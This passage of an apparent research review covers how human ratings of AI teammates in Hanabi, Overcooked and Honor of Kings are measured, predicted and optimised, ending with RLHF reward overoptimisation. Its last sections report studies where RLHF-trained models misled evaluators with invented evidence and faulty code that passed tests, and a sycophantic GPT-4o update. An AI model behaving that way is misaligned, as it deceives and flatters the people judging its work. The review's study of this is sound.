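| Cross-play, same method | Average score with agents from other training runs | 0.23 | – |
| Cross-play, unrelated agents | Average score with agents built in other ways | 0.05* | 0.37 |
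| Action entropy | How evenly the agent uses the possible actions | 0.30 | −0.09* |
| Response entropy | The same for pairs of an action and the reply to it | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Instantaneous coordination | How much one player's action reveals about the partner's next one | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Context independence | How closely each situation goes with one particular action | −0.22 | −0.03* |
| Dominated discards | Share of turns spent discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 | −0.45 |
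| Dominated plays | Share of turns spent playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.06* | 0.33 |
| Dominant plays | Share of turns spent playing a card known to be playable | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Action entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

where p(x) is the share of the agent's turns on which it takes action x. A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions, since they can play or discard any of five cards and hint any of five colours or five numbers. An agent that always did the same thing would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 equally would have an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0. The eight agents ranged from 2.56 (HolmesBot) to 2.91 (RandomBot).

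Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one action and the next. It is zero if the two are unrelated and high if, for example, a player nearly always responds to a number hint by playing a card. The researchers expected people to dislike both extremes, because a team that only reacts to the last move can't plan ahead. So they fitted an upside-down parabola to this metric and straight lines to all the others. A parabola is more flexible than a line, which gives this metric an advantage in the comparison.

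A dominated action is worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. For example, if the red pile has reached 3 and an agent knows that its first card is a red 2, playing that card just loses a bomb token. The researchers looked only one move ahead because people can't see far ahead, and a move that would pay off ten turns later may still look like a blunder.

None of the correlations is strong. The score with people accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and a game score ten points higher went with a rating only about two points higher. Even the best predictor, instantaneous coordination, accounts for about 11%.

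Including RandomBot, which has the highest action entropy and the worst ratings, lowers the correlation between action entropy and ratings from 0.30 to slightly below zero. Varied play goes with good ratings only among agents that play sensibly, and a developer who trained an agent to maximise action entropy would get something like RandomBot. This would be an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

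Including RandomBot also makes dominated plays look desirable, because it loses so quickly that it seldom has enough information to show that one of its cards is unplayable. HolmesBot's games are short too. Excluding both agents changes the correlation for dominated plays to −0.16 (p = 0.003), which is borderline by the study's corrected threshold of 0.0028.

### Moves that people questioned

The button for reporting questionable moves gives more direct evidence about dominated actions. Of the clicks people made after the agent played a card, 43% concerned a card the agent knew to be unplayable. Of the clicks after a discard, 13% concerned a card the agent knew to be playable.

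For most of the agents, dominated plays made up about 1% of turns in games with other AI agents. Roughly a third of the turns in a high-scoring game are plays, so about 3% of the cards these agents played would have been dominated plays. Unless such plays are far more common in games with people, they drew far more than their share of complaints. Each click refers to a particular move, so this evidence doesn't depend on comparing a handful of agents, but it doesn't show how much a single bad move lowers the final rating.

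Siu's group estimates that a rise of one percentage point in dominated discards lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points. But the agents other than RandomBot ranged only from 0% to 0.5% on this metric, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond their data. It also assumes that the discards caused the low ratings, which a correlation can't show.

### Hundreds of ratings, but only seven agents

Most of the correlations have p-values of 0.001 or less, because the 241 participants gave 482 ratings. These p-values overstate the evidence for every metric except the score with people. Self-play score, for example, has one value per agent, so every rating of SmartBot is paired with the same score. A developer who wants to predict how people will rate a new agent has seven data points from the study, or eight with RandomBot.

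For any metric with one value per agent,

r(individual ratings) = r(average rating of each agent) × η

where η² is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between agents, as opposed to between people who rated the same agent. If people disagree widely about each agent, η is small, and even a metric that ranked the agents perfectly would have a low correlation with individual ratings. The low correlations in the table therefore don't prove that the metrics are bad at ranking agents.

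The paper doesn't report η, but it must be at least about 0.33, because instantaneous coordination reaches that correlation and a metric with one value per agent can't explain more variation than there is between agents. Dividing the other correlations by 0.33 gives the strongest relationship each metric could have with the agents' average ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with individual ratings | Largest possible correlation with agents' averages |
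|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Response entropy | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Context independence | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| Dominated discards | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Self-play | 0.17 | 0.51 |

With seven agents, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and stronger than about 0.93 to meet the study's corrected threshold. Only action entropy could meet the first threshold, and none of these metrics could meet the second.

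Three of the seven agents, the off-belief agents, share a training method. All three have higher action entropy and response entropy than the other four, and lower instantaneous coordination and context independence. People liked the off-belief agents, so any metric that sets them apart will correlate with ratings, whatever the reason people liked them. The researchers tried to separate the metrics in a joint analysis, but the metrics were too closely related to give stable results. Researchers could test the dominated-action metric directly by blocking one agent from taking dominated actions and seeing whether its ratings rose.

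### Score with people against score with AI

Siu's group concludes that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its rating better than its score with people does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a participant's score comes from three games and depends on the shuffle and their own skill, while the AI scores are averages over many games. The 0.23 for cross-play within a method also covers only the five trained agents, while the 0.20 for score with people covers seven.

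A fairer comparison would use each agent's average score with people. That score might predict ratings fairly well, since people scored higher with the off-belief agents than with Other-Play and Any-Play, and tended to rate the off-belief agents higher too. Cross-play scores with unrelated agents were misleading, because Other-Play and Any-Play came top with about 16 points while the off-belief agents averaged 12.5 to 14.8. Those scores depend heavily on which agents are in the pool, and this pool included several versions of SAD, the method this Other-Play agent builds on.

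### Why SmartBot lost its lead

SmartBot and Other-Play had similar teamwork ratings. Siu's group presents this as agreeing with the 2021 experiment, but participants in that experiment clearly preferred SmartBot.

Experience could explain part of the difference. In 2021, the dislike of Other-Play came mainly from the 19 of 29 participants (66%) who rated their experience above 5 out of 7. In the larger study, only 93 of 241 (39%) rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more, and many had never played. Suppose experts always prefer SmartBot by the same amount and novices have no preference. If all 93 counted as experts, the average preference would be about three-fifths (39/66) of what it was in 2021. The true fraction would be lower, because those who answered 4 or 5 would have counted as novices in 2021. A change in experience could therefore shrink the preference considerably, but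 probably wouldn't remove it. The researchers could check this by comparing the ratings of experienced and inexperienced players, but they have not published that comparison.

The form of the questions probably matters too. The strongest evidence from 2021 came from people who had played with both agents and compared them directly. The larger study had 28 possible pairs of agents, so on average fewer than nine people played with each pair. Other-Play had the fewest participants because it was added late. Most of the comparison is therefore between ratings from different people, some of whom rate everything highly. The teamwork rating also leaves out comfort, which favoured SmartBot in 2021, and includes trust, which did not differ significantly in the ratings after each game. Given these differences, it is quite possible that experienced players still prefer SmartBot to Other-Play and that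 the larger study missed this preference.

### Human proxy agents

A human proxy agent can play thousands of games in place of a person. Dizdarević and colleagues built theirs from 101,096 two-player Hanabi games on a website whose players share a system of conventions. They first trained two networks to predict each player's next move. Imitation alone tends to break down in unfamiliar situations, and when these networks played with copies of themselves, they scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the networks, with a penalty for departing from human play. The resulting proxies scored 0 in at most 0.1% of games and averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, close to the human average of 23.1.

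To check that the proxies still played like people, the researchers tested them on human games held out of training. The proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, down from 66% and 71% before the extra training. The person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints at about the same rate as people.

If developers could train with these proxies freely, their agents might learn the proxies' quirks and score well without becoming better partners for people. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge therefore keeps the proxies on a server. Entrants register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. They can use a small public set of human games for training. The researchers tested several agents to provide a baseline:

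| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitator of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions explained | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 |

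The proxies score an average of 22.76 when paired with each other and with copies of themselves. The off-belief agent came closest to this score without human data, while the methods that learned from the small public dataset did worse. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

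Each average is precise because it covers a thousand games, but the fictitious co-play and self-play agents each came from a single random seed, so a different seed could have produced quite different scores.

The ranking fits the limited evidence from people. The off-belief agents did better than Other-Play when paired with participants in the larger Hanabi study, and Other-Play did better than a self-play bot when paired with players at the board game club. But the proxies imitate people who know a particular set of conventions, so they may be poor stand-ins for beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is to have people play with the proxies and compare them with human partners.

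Even a perfect proxy of this kind would predict only the score, because it produces no rating of its partner. An evaluator could still improve the other metrics by counting dominated actions in games with the proxy, where the agent receives humanlike hints, instead of in games with an arbitrary pool of AI agents. Nobody appears to have tested whether this predicts ratings better.

### Language models as judges

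Another option is to have a language model read a record of the interaction and predict the rating. The 2026 research on this mostly concerns assistants and customer-service agents, and no published study appears to have tried it with Hanabi or Overcooked partners.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. Two language models also gave satisfaction ratings, which correlated with the human ones at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the people agreed with each other (0.85). However, the people read the conversations without taking part in them, so this shows only that a model can predict an onlooker's opinion.

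Ratings from people who take part in the interaction may be harder to predict. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers and then rated the agent. The language model GPT-5.1 rated the interactions higher than the participants did, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed.

These findings are compatible, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. A judge that gave every agent two marks too many would still rank the agents correctly. The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues used only one agent, so it can't show whether the judge and the participants would have rated the same agent highest.

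A judge's rating also depends on who the agent talked to. The agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people. The simulated customers tended to volunteer information and rarely expressed frustration, so ratings based only on those conversations don't measure how the agent handles an impatient person.

Judges can also misrank agents that differ only slightly. Bodhwani and colleagues tested a judge that assessed how well 25 agents had served the customer. Its ranking correlated with the agents' actual success at 0.94, but when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it preferred the less successful one 31% of the time. If judges have similar trouble predicting ratings, they would be least reliable for agents of similar quality, which developers most often have to choose between. The judge, a Claude model, also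 favoured other Claude models by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a judge from another company.

Predicting satisfaction is also different from predicting success. Of the 40 conversations that the human panel rated as satisfactory, 23 had failed the customer's task, about the same failure rate as in the whole sample. A judge that reproduced the panel's ratings perfectly would also rate those 23 conversations as satisfactory, so a developer needs to check task success separately.

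Training may make the predictions more accurate. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares specially trained simulated users with language models given only instructions. The trained simulators' ratings were closer to those real users gave in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents.

A language model can label particular behaviours instead of predicting an overall rating. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses language-model judges to label agents' messages on six dimensions of teamwork. Two people checked a sample of 40 messages, only six or seven per dimension, which is enough to reveal gross errors but not a moderate bias. Anyone can check such labels against the record, as with dominated actions in Hanabi, but researchers would still need human ratings to find out which behaviours matter to people.

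The larger Hanabi study would be a natural first test for game partners. A language model could read the game records and predict each participant's teamwork rating. Researchers should withhold all the games with one agent, fit the predictor to the rest and test it on the withheld games, repeating this for each agent. If they withheld random games instead, the predictor could do well just by identifying SmartBot or an off-belief agent and predicting that agent's usual rating.

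## Training and choosing agents that people rate well

Developers who can measure or predict ratings can also try to raise them. In earlier experiments, training with hidden-preference partners or in many kitchens made agents more adaptable, and the Omit agent's rule kept it away from its partner's targets. Developers can also keep an agent close to human play, let people adjust its behaviour, reward it for helping its partner, or penalise moves that look bad. Some of these methods lower the score more than others, and not all of them are supported by evidence from people.

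### Staying close to human play

An agent trained only for score can settle on conventions that nobody else uses. To prevent this, developers can penalise it for playing differently from an imitator, a program trained to copy people. For their human proxies in Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues minimised

loss = (1 − λ) × reward loss + λ × KL divergence

The reward loss falls as the agent learns to earn more points. The KL divergence measures how far the agent's choices are from the imitator's:

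KL divergence = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the imitator makes move a in the current situation, and q(a) is the probability that the agent does. Suppose the imitator chooses one hint 60% of the time and another 40%. If the agent does the same, the divergence is 0. If the agent chooses them 70% and 30% of the time, the divergence is 0.02, but at 95% and 5% it is 0.56. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the agent almost never makes a move that people often make.

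Only the reward counts when λ = 0, and the agent copies the imitator when λ = 1. To test values in between, the researchers trained eight agents, all starting as copies of the same imitator. The table shows six of them, with results from 5,000 self-play games each. The last column shows how often the agent's first choice matched the person's move in human games held out from training.

| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring 0 | Match with human moves |
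|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

When λ was 0 or 0.01, the agents lost the human habits they had started with. They outscored the imitator in self-play, but when they played with the imitator, the team did worse than two copies of the imitator. At λ = 0.70, the agent stayed so close to the imitator that it kept some of the imitator's failures, including games that scored 0. The best self-play average, 23.42, came at λ = 0.13, so a moderate penalty improved self-play. The best value will differ in other games because it depends on the size of the rewards and on other training settings.

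The method also needs a good imitator. An imitator trained on only 1,000 human games matched 46% of people's moves, compared with 67% for one trained on the full dataset. When the researchers used the weaker imitator to train an agent with the penalty, the agent averaged under 13 points with the human proxies.

### Two Hanabi experiments with people

These tests involved only programs. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested a related method with people. They trained an imitator on about 235,000 games from a public website. The usual next step is to train an agent to score as highly as possible with the imitator as its partner. But the agent may then discover odd moves that happen to make the imitator play better and would only confuse a person. Their own agent, piKL3, differs from this baseline in three ways:

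- It trains with imitators of several skill levels. The stronger ones learned from games in which the original imitator looked ahead before each move.
- It favours moves that people often make.
- During a real game, it looks ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

For the second of these, the agent chooses the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + 0.1 × ln p(a)

where Q(a) is the number of points it expects to earn after move a. Suppose people choose one hint half the time and another only 1% of the time. The agent gives the rare hint only if it expects that hint to earn at least 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.4 points, more than the common one. A small expected advantage might be an error in the agent's estimate, so it makes sense to ignore it.

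In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with a human expert, one with the baseline agent and one with piKL3, in random order and without knowing which was which. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Games in which the team lost all its bomb tokens scored 0.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
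| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts, but its overall lead of 2.6 points is less than 1.5 standard errors. Expert participants did much better with another expert, probably because they knew the same conventions. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly.

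In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the baseline (p = 0.097), and 32% of their games with piKL3 were perfect, compared with 23% with the baseline (p = 0.058). Judging by the standard errors, these p-values are one-sided and were calculated as if the games were independent. Two-sided values would be about 0.19 and 0.12, so the improvement is plausible but not well established.

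Neither experiment suggests that staying close to human play lowers scores. But the researchers didn't test the three changes separately, so the penalty might have contributed little to piKL3's results. They also report only scores, so we don't know whether people liked the agent more. The 241-person Hanabi study in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* could have helped answer this, but it left out piKL3 because the model wasn't public.

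### Letting people set the behaviour

Imitation gives everyone the same typical partner. McDonald and Gonzalez instead let each person adjust the agent. In their method, Behavior Shaping, the agent's reward in Overcooked is

game reward + ω₁ψ₁ + ω₂ψ₂ + ω₃ψ₃

Each ψ records one of the agent's own actions: delivering a dish, putting an onion in a pot or putting soup in a dish. At the start of every training round, the program draws each weight ω at random from a bell curve centred on 0 and shows the weights to the agent, so a single agent learns many styles of play. After training, a person can set each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage").

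If a person discourages deliveries, a delivered dish still earns both cooks 1 point, but the agent loses 1 point if it made the delivery itself. The agent does better when its partner delivers, so it learns to leave deliveries to its partner.

Training under random weights is similar to training with varied partners, so it might produce a better partner even if nobody adjusts the weights. To test this in the first experiment, with 59 people, the researchers set every weight to 0, hid the controls and compared the agent with one trained by ordinary self-play. Teams with the Behavior Shaping agent scored significantly higher in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. The exception was Forced Coordination, where each of the three jobs can be done by only one of the cooks, so changing the weights produces little variety.

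The second experiment tested control itself. Each of 116 people played in two kitchens with three versions of the agent:

- **Controllable:** the person chose the settings before each round.
- **Fixed:** the person saw the settings but couldn't change them.
- **Hidden:** the person neither saw nor chose the settings.

The program chose the fixed and hidden settings at random. After each round, people rated how much they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with, on a 21-step scale. The first two rows below show differences from the hidden version in a model that holds the score constant. An asterisk marks differences that were not significant.

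| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +1.76 | +0.39* | +0.18* |
| Controllable | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings made the agent more predictable, but people found it more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings. Choosing the settings raised enjoyment about as much as 1.1 extra dishes (1.39/1.23). People also gave the agent lower ratings when it seemed to ignore its settings, especially if they had chosen them.

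The higher effectiveness rating is odd because it appeared even at the same score. People may have found it easier to plan around a partner they had set up, or judged the results of their own choices more kindly.

For the last round in each kitchen, participants chose which version to play with. They earned a bonus for each dish, so their choice could affect their pay. The researchers' model, which again accounts for score, predicts that most people would choose the controllable version in every kitchen. This result makes it less likely that people were only being polite on the questionnaire.

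Letting people control an agent can lower the score if they choose poor settings. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings would have scored at least as well on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some score for a more predictable partner. But there were nine possible combinations, and people had only three rounds with the controllable version before making their final choice, so many may not have known which settings scored best. Showing people each combination's average score would reveal whether they still chose lower-scoring ones.

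### Rewarding the agent for helping its partner

Controls work only if people know what they want the agent to do. It may be easier for them to say what they want to achieve themselves. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues tried rewarding an agent for its partner's achievements. They used Honor of Kings, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy the crystal in each other's base. When they asked 30 experienced players about their goals, a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score got more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in team fights, have more highlights (such as defeating several opponents in a row) and collect more resources.

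The obvious approach is to maximise

(expected reward for the team's task) + α × (expected reward for the person's goals)

where α sets how much the person's goals count. The researchers started from Wukong, an agent trained to win, and continued its training with this objective. The resulting agent followed its partner around for the whole game, and its win rate dropped sharply. They think it received credit for things the person would have achieved without help.

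Their solution measures help against a baseline. They first estimate how well the person would do from any point in the game with the original Wukong agents. The person's gain, Δ, is how much better they do when the new agent takes a particular action. Training then favours actions with a high value of

A + α × (Δ − Δ̂)

where A is how much the action improves the team's prospects compared with what the agent normally achieves from that point, and Δ̂ is the average gain from actions that help the person. The researchers set α to 2.

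For example, suppose the person would earn 5 points towards their own goals with the original agents. If an agent protects the person and they earn 9 instead, the gain is 4. If helpful actions bring an average gain of 3, the value of protecting the person rises by 2 × (4 − 3) = 2. If the agent only follows the person and they still earn 5, the gain is 0 and the value of following falls by 6.

The baseline may not fully explain why this agent did better. In theory, subtracting an amount that depends only on the state of the game leaves the average training update unchanged. The baseline and Δ̂ both depend only on the state, though they can still matter in practice because training is noisy. The paper also mentions a filter that removes unhelpful actions, which would change the average update, but the published update formula doesn't include it.

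The same 30 players, half of them in the game's top 1% and half in the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. Each player's four teammates were either the original agents or the new ones, and the players weren't told which. After each match, they rated the agents from 1 to 5.

| | Top 1%, original | Top 1%, new | Top 30%, original | Top 30%, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
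| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

People won less often with the new agents but rated them more than a point higher. One participant wrote that the agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do". The new agents started as copies of the old ones and differed only in their further training, so this is some of the clearest evidence that developers can train agents to get better ratings even as their scores fall.

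The size of the drop in win rate is uncertain. The reported win rates are consistent with about 300 matches with each type of agent, which would make the overall drop 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of 3 points to a fall of about 12. A small real drop is likely, since the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games. A win paid participants an extra $2, so a drop of 4.7 points meant losing about 9 cents per match.

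The instructions may have exaggerated the difference in ratings. Before playing, participants read that their AI teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. The original agents had not been trained to do that, so people may have rated them lower for not doing what the instructions promised. Repeating the experiment without that statement would show how much it affected the ratings.

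Developers can adjust the trade-off in two ways. They can change α. Raising it improves the person's results but lowers the win rate, and if α is too high, the team loses so often that even the person's MVP score suffers. They can also have the agent help with personal goals only when it estimates that the team's chance of winning is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the team wins more games but the person gets less help.

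### Penalising moves that look bad

Besides learning what to do for their partners, as the agents in Honor of Kings did, agents could learn what to avoid. Siu's group proposes training agents to score well while avoiding moves that people would see as dominated, such as discarding a card the agent knows it can play. The group suggests using the correlations from its Hanabi study to decide how much weight to give each kind of move, but those correlations came from only a handful of agents and are a poor basis for choosing exact penalties.

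Many of these moves are real mistakes, and avoiding them should raise the score as well as the ratings. But some good moves only look like mistakes. Suppose an agent knows its first card is a playable red 3 and sees that its partner holds the other red 3. Discarding its own copy regains a hint token, and the team still gets the point if the partner understands the discard as a signal to play the other copy. The study's measure, which covers only one move ahead, would count this discard as dominated.

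Siu's group gives an example from the board game Go. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move, now known as Move 37, that people first took for a mistake and later saw as decisive. Lee was AlphaGo's opponent, so the move could work without his trust. A human teammate might have lost confidence in the program and stopped cooperating, which could have hurt the team more than the move helped.

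A penalty can discourage such moves without ruling them out. If the agent loses c points of reward for each move that looks bad, it will still make one when it expects to gain more than c points over its best ordinary-looking move. With c = 0.3, it would skip a strange discard worth an extra 0.1 points but make one worth an extra 1 point. A suitable value for c would be the average number of points lost by confusing the partner, which researchers could estimate from how people play after a surprising move.

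Whether a move looks bad also depends on the partner. An expert might recognise the red 3 discard as a signal, while a beginner would probably see it as a waste. A penalty based on beginners' complaints could therefore make the agent a worse partner for experts.

The alternative, which Siu's group also suggests, is to explain unusual moves to people before the game. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) provides some support for this. It trained Hanabi agents to follow a strategy stated in plain language, and people played much better with them when they knew the instruction. Explaining the moves lets the agent keep the good ones, but it takes people time and might not make the agent more enjoyable. In the Overcooked experiment, showing people the agent's settings without letting them choose made the agent more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable.

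No one appears to have published an experiment in which people rated an agent trained with such a penalty, so the penalty's effects on ratings and score are unknown.

### Choosing between agents

All these methods can produce a range of agents, for example by varying λ, α or c. A developer then has to decide how much score to give up for better ratings. Adding the two measures together would require an exchange rate between points and ratings, which is hard to justify. A simpler approach is to limit the loss of score and choose the best-rated agent within that limit.

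Suppose a developer has five Hanabi agents and decides, before seeing any results, to accept a loss of at most 2 points. People play with all five and rate them from 1 to 7. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent | Score with people | Loss compared with A | Largest plausible loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.4 | – | – | 3.9 |
| B | 20.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| C | 19.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
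| D | 18.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| E | 17.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

E has the best rating but loses more points than the limit allows. D's measured loss is just within the limit, but if each difference in score has a standard error of 0.6 points, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 1 point above the measured loss, so D could plausibly lose 2.9 points. Only A, B and C stay within the limit when it is applied to the largest plausible loss, and C has the best rating of the three.

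The developer should then test C against A with new participants, because choosing the best-rated agent also favours agents whose ratings were high by chance. If each average rating has a standard error of 0.2, the best-rated of three equally good agents will seem about 0.17 points better than it is, and the best-rated of 20 will seem about 0.37 points better. New ratings don't have this bias. The new test should confirm that people rate C higher than A and that C's largest plausible loss is still under 2 points.

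The second condition needs more people when an agent is close to the limit. With the 6-point standard deviation estimated from the 2021 Hanabi experiment, the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of success is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (6 / (limit − true loss))²

This is about 114 people for C, which has a true loss of 0.6 points, and would be about 22,000 for D, which has a true loss of 1.9 points.

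If C fails, the developer should either keep A and train new agents or test other existing agents with a correction for the number of tests.

The right limit depends on what the score is for. Losing two points may not matter to people who play Hanabi for fun, but a team trying for perfect games would probably accept almost no loss. The developer can ask the intended players in advance how many points they would give up. Choosing among a few finished agents also puts much less optimisation pressure on the ratings than training directly on them.

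## When ratings become the target

Training directly on ratings might capture what the game score leaves out. In their Coins paper, McKee and colleagues suggest that people's preferences could be a valuable objective to optimise. But they also cite Strathern's warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and add that preferences "are not a panacea". A rating is also a proxy, because it records what someone thought of a partner, which may differ from how much the partner helped them.

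Most of the evidence comes from language models, because developers have trained them on people's judgements for years.

### From ratings to a reward model

As in the summary experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, developers usually train the agent on the predictions of a reward model, a second program that learns what people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically works like this:

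1. People compare pairs of replies, or pairs of games, and choose the better one.
2. The reward model learns to give each reply a number r that predicts these choices, like the utilities in the Bradley–Terry model. It can also score replies that nobody has rated.
3. The agent trains to raise r.
4. As the agent changes, its replies look less like the ones people compared. The reward model overrates some of these unfamiliar replies, and training makes them more common.

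Suppose Overcooked players gave low ratings to agents that kept bumping into them, and the reward model learned that few collisions mean a good partner. An agent trained on the model's predictions might stand in a corner for the whole game. Its predicted rating would be high, but real players would soon complain.

A prediction error occurs when the reward model is wrong about what people would say. In a judgement error, people themselves approve of something that doesn't help them. New ratings reveal a prediction error because they fall while the model's predictions rise, but they can't reveal a judgement error because the ratings and predictions rise together.

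### How much optimisation a reward model can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people so that they could track prediction errors without collecting new ratings at every stage. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

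The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the predicted score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained language model and the original, which measures how far training has moved it. If the model writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score,

gold score = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning,

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much there is to gain, and β how quickly the reward model's errors erode that gain. When the model keeps the best of n replies, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Bell-curve noise can't explain these declines, because it would only slow the rise.

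Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Studies of game partners collect less data than that. The Hanabi experiment with 241 people produced 482 ratings, and McDonald and Gonzalez's first Overcooked experiment produced 590 comparisons. A reward model that uses only a few game statistics might need less data than one that processes text, but a developer would have to test this.

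Penalising the language model for moving away from its original version had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage without making the reward model more accurate.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

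√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K reaches about ln M, moving further from the original model gains nothing and risks a fall. Collecting more data helps, but slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

Some methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they have the same problem, and that correcting for the length of replies didn't fix it.

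All three studies used a model's verdicts in place of people's, so they can't show whether people would have judged correctly.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people misjudge its outputs more often. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

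The training never rewarded correctness itself. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that the students mostly relied on simple tests.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
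|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect outputs that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

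After RLHF, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless.

The researchers also trained models on true correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But the models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

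### Flattery

A language model can also win approval by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

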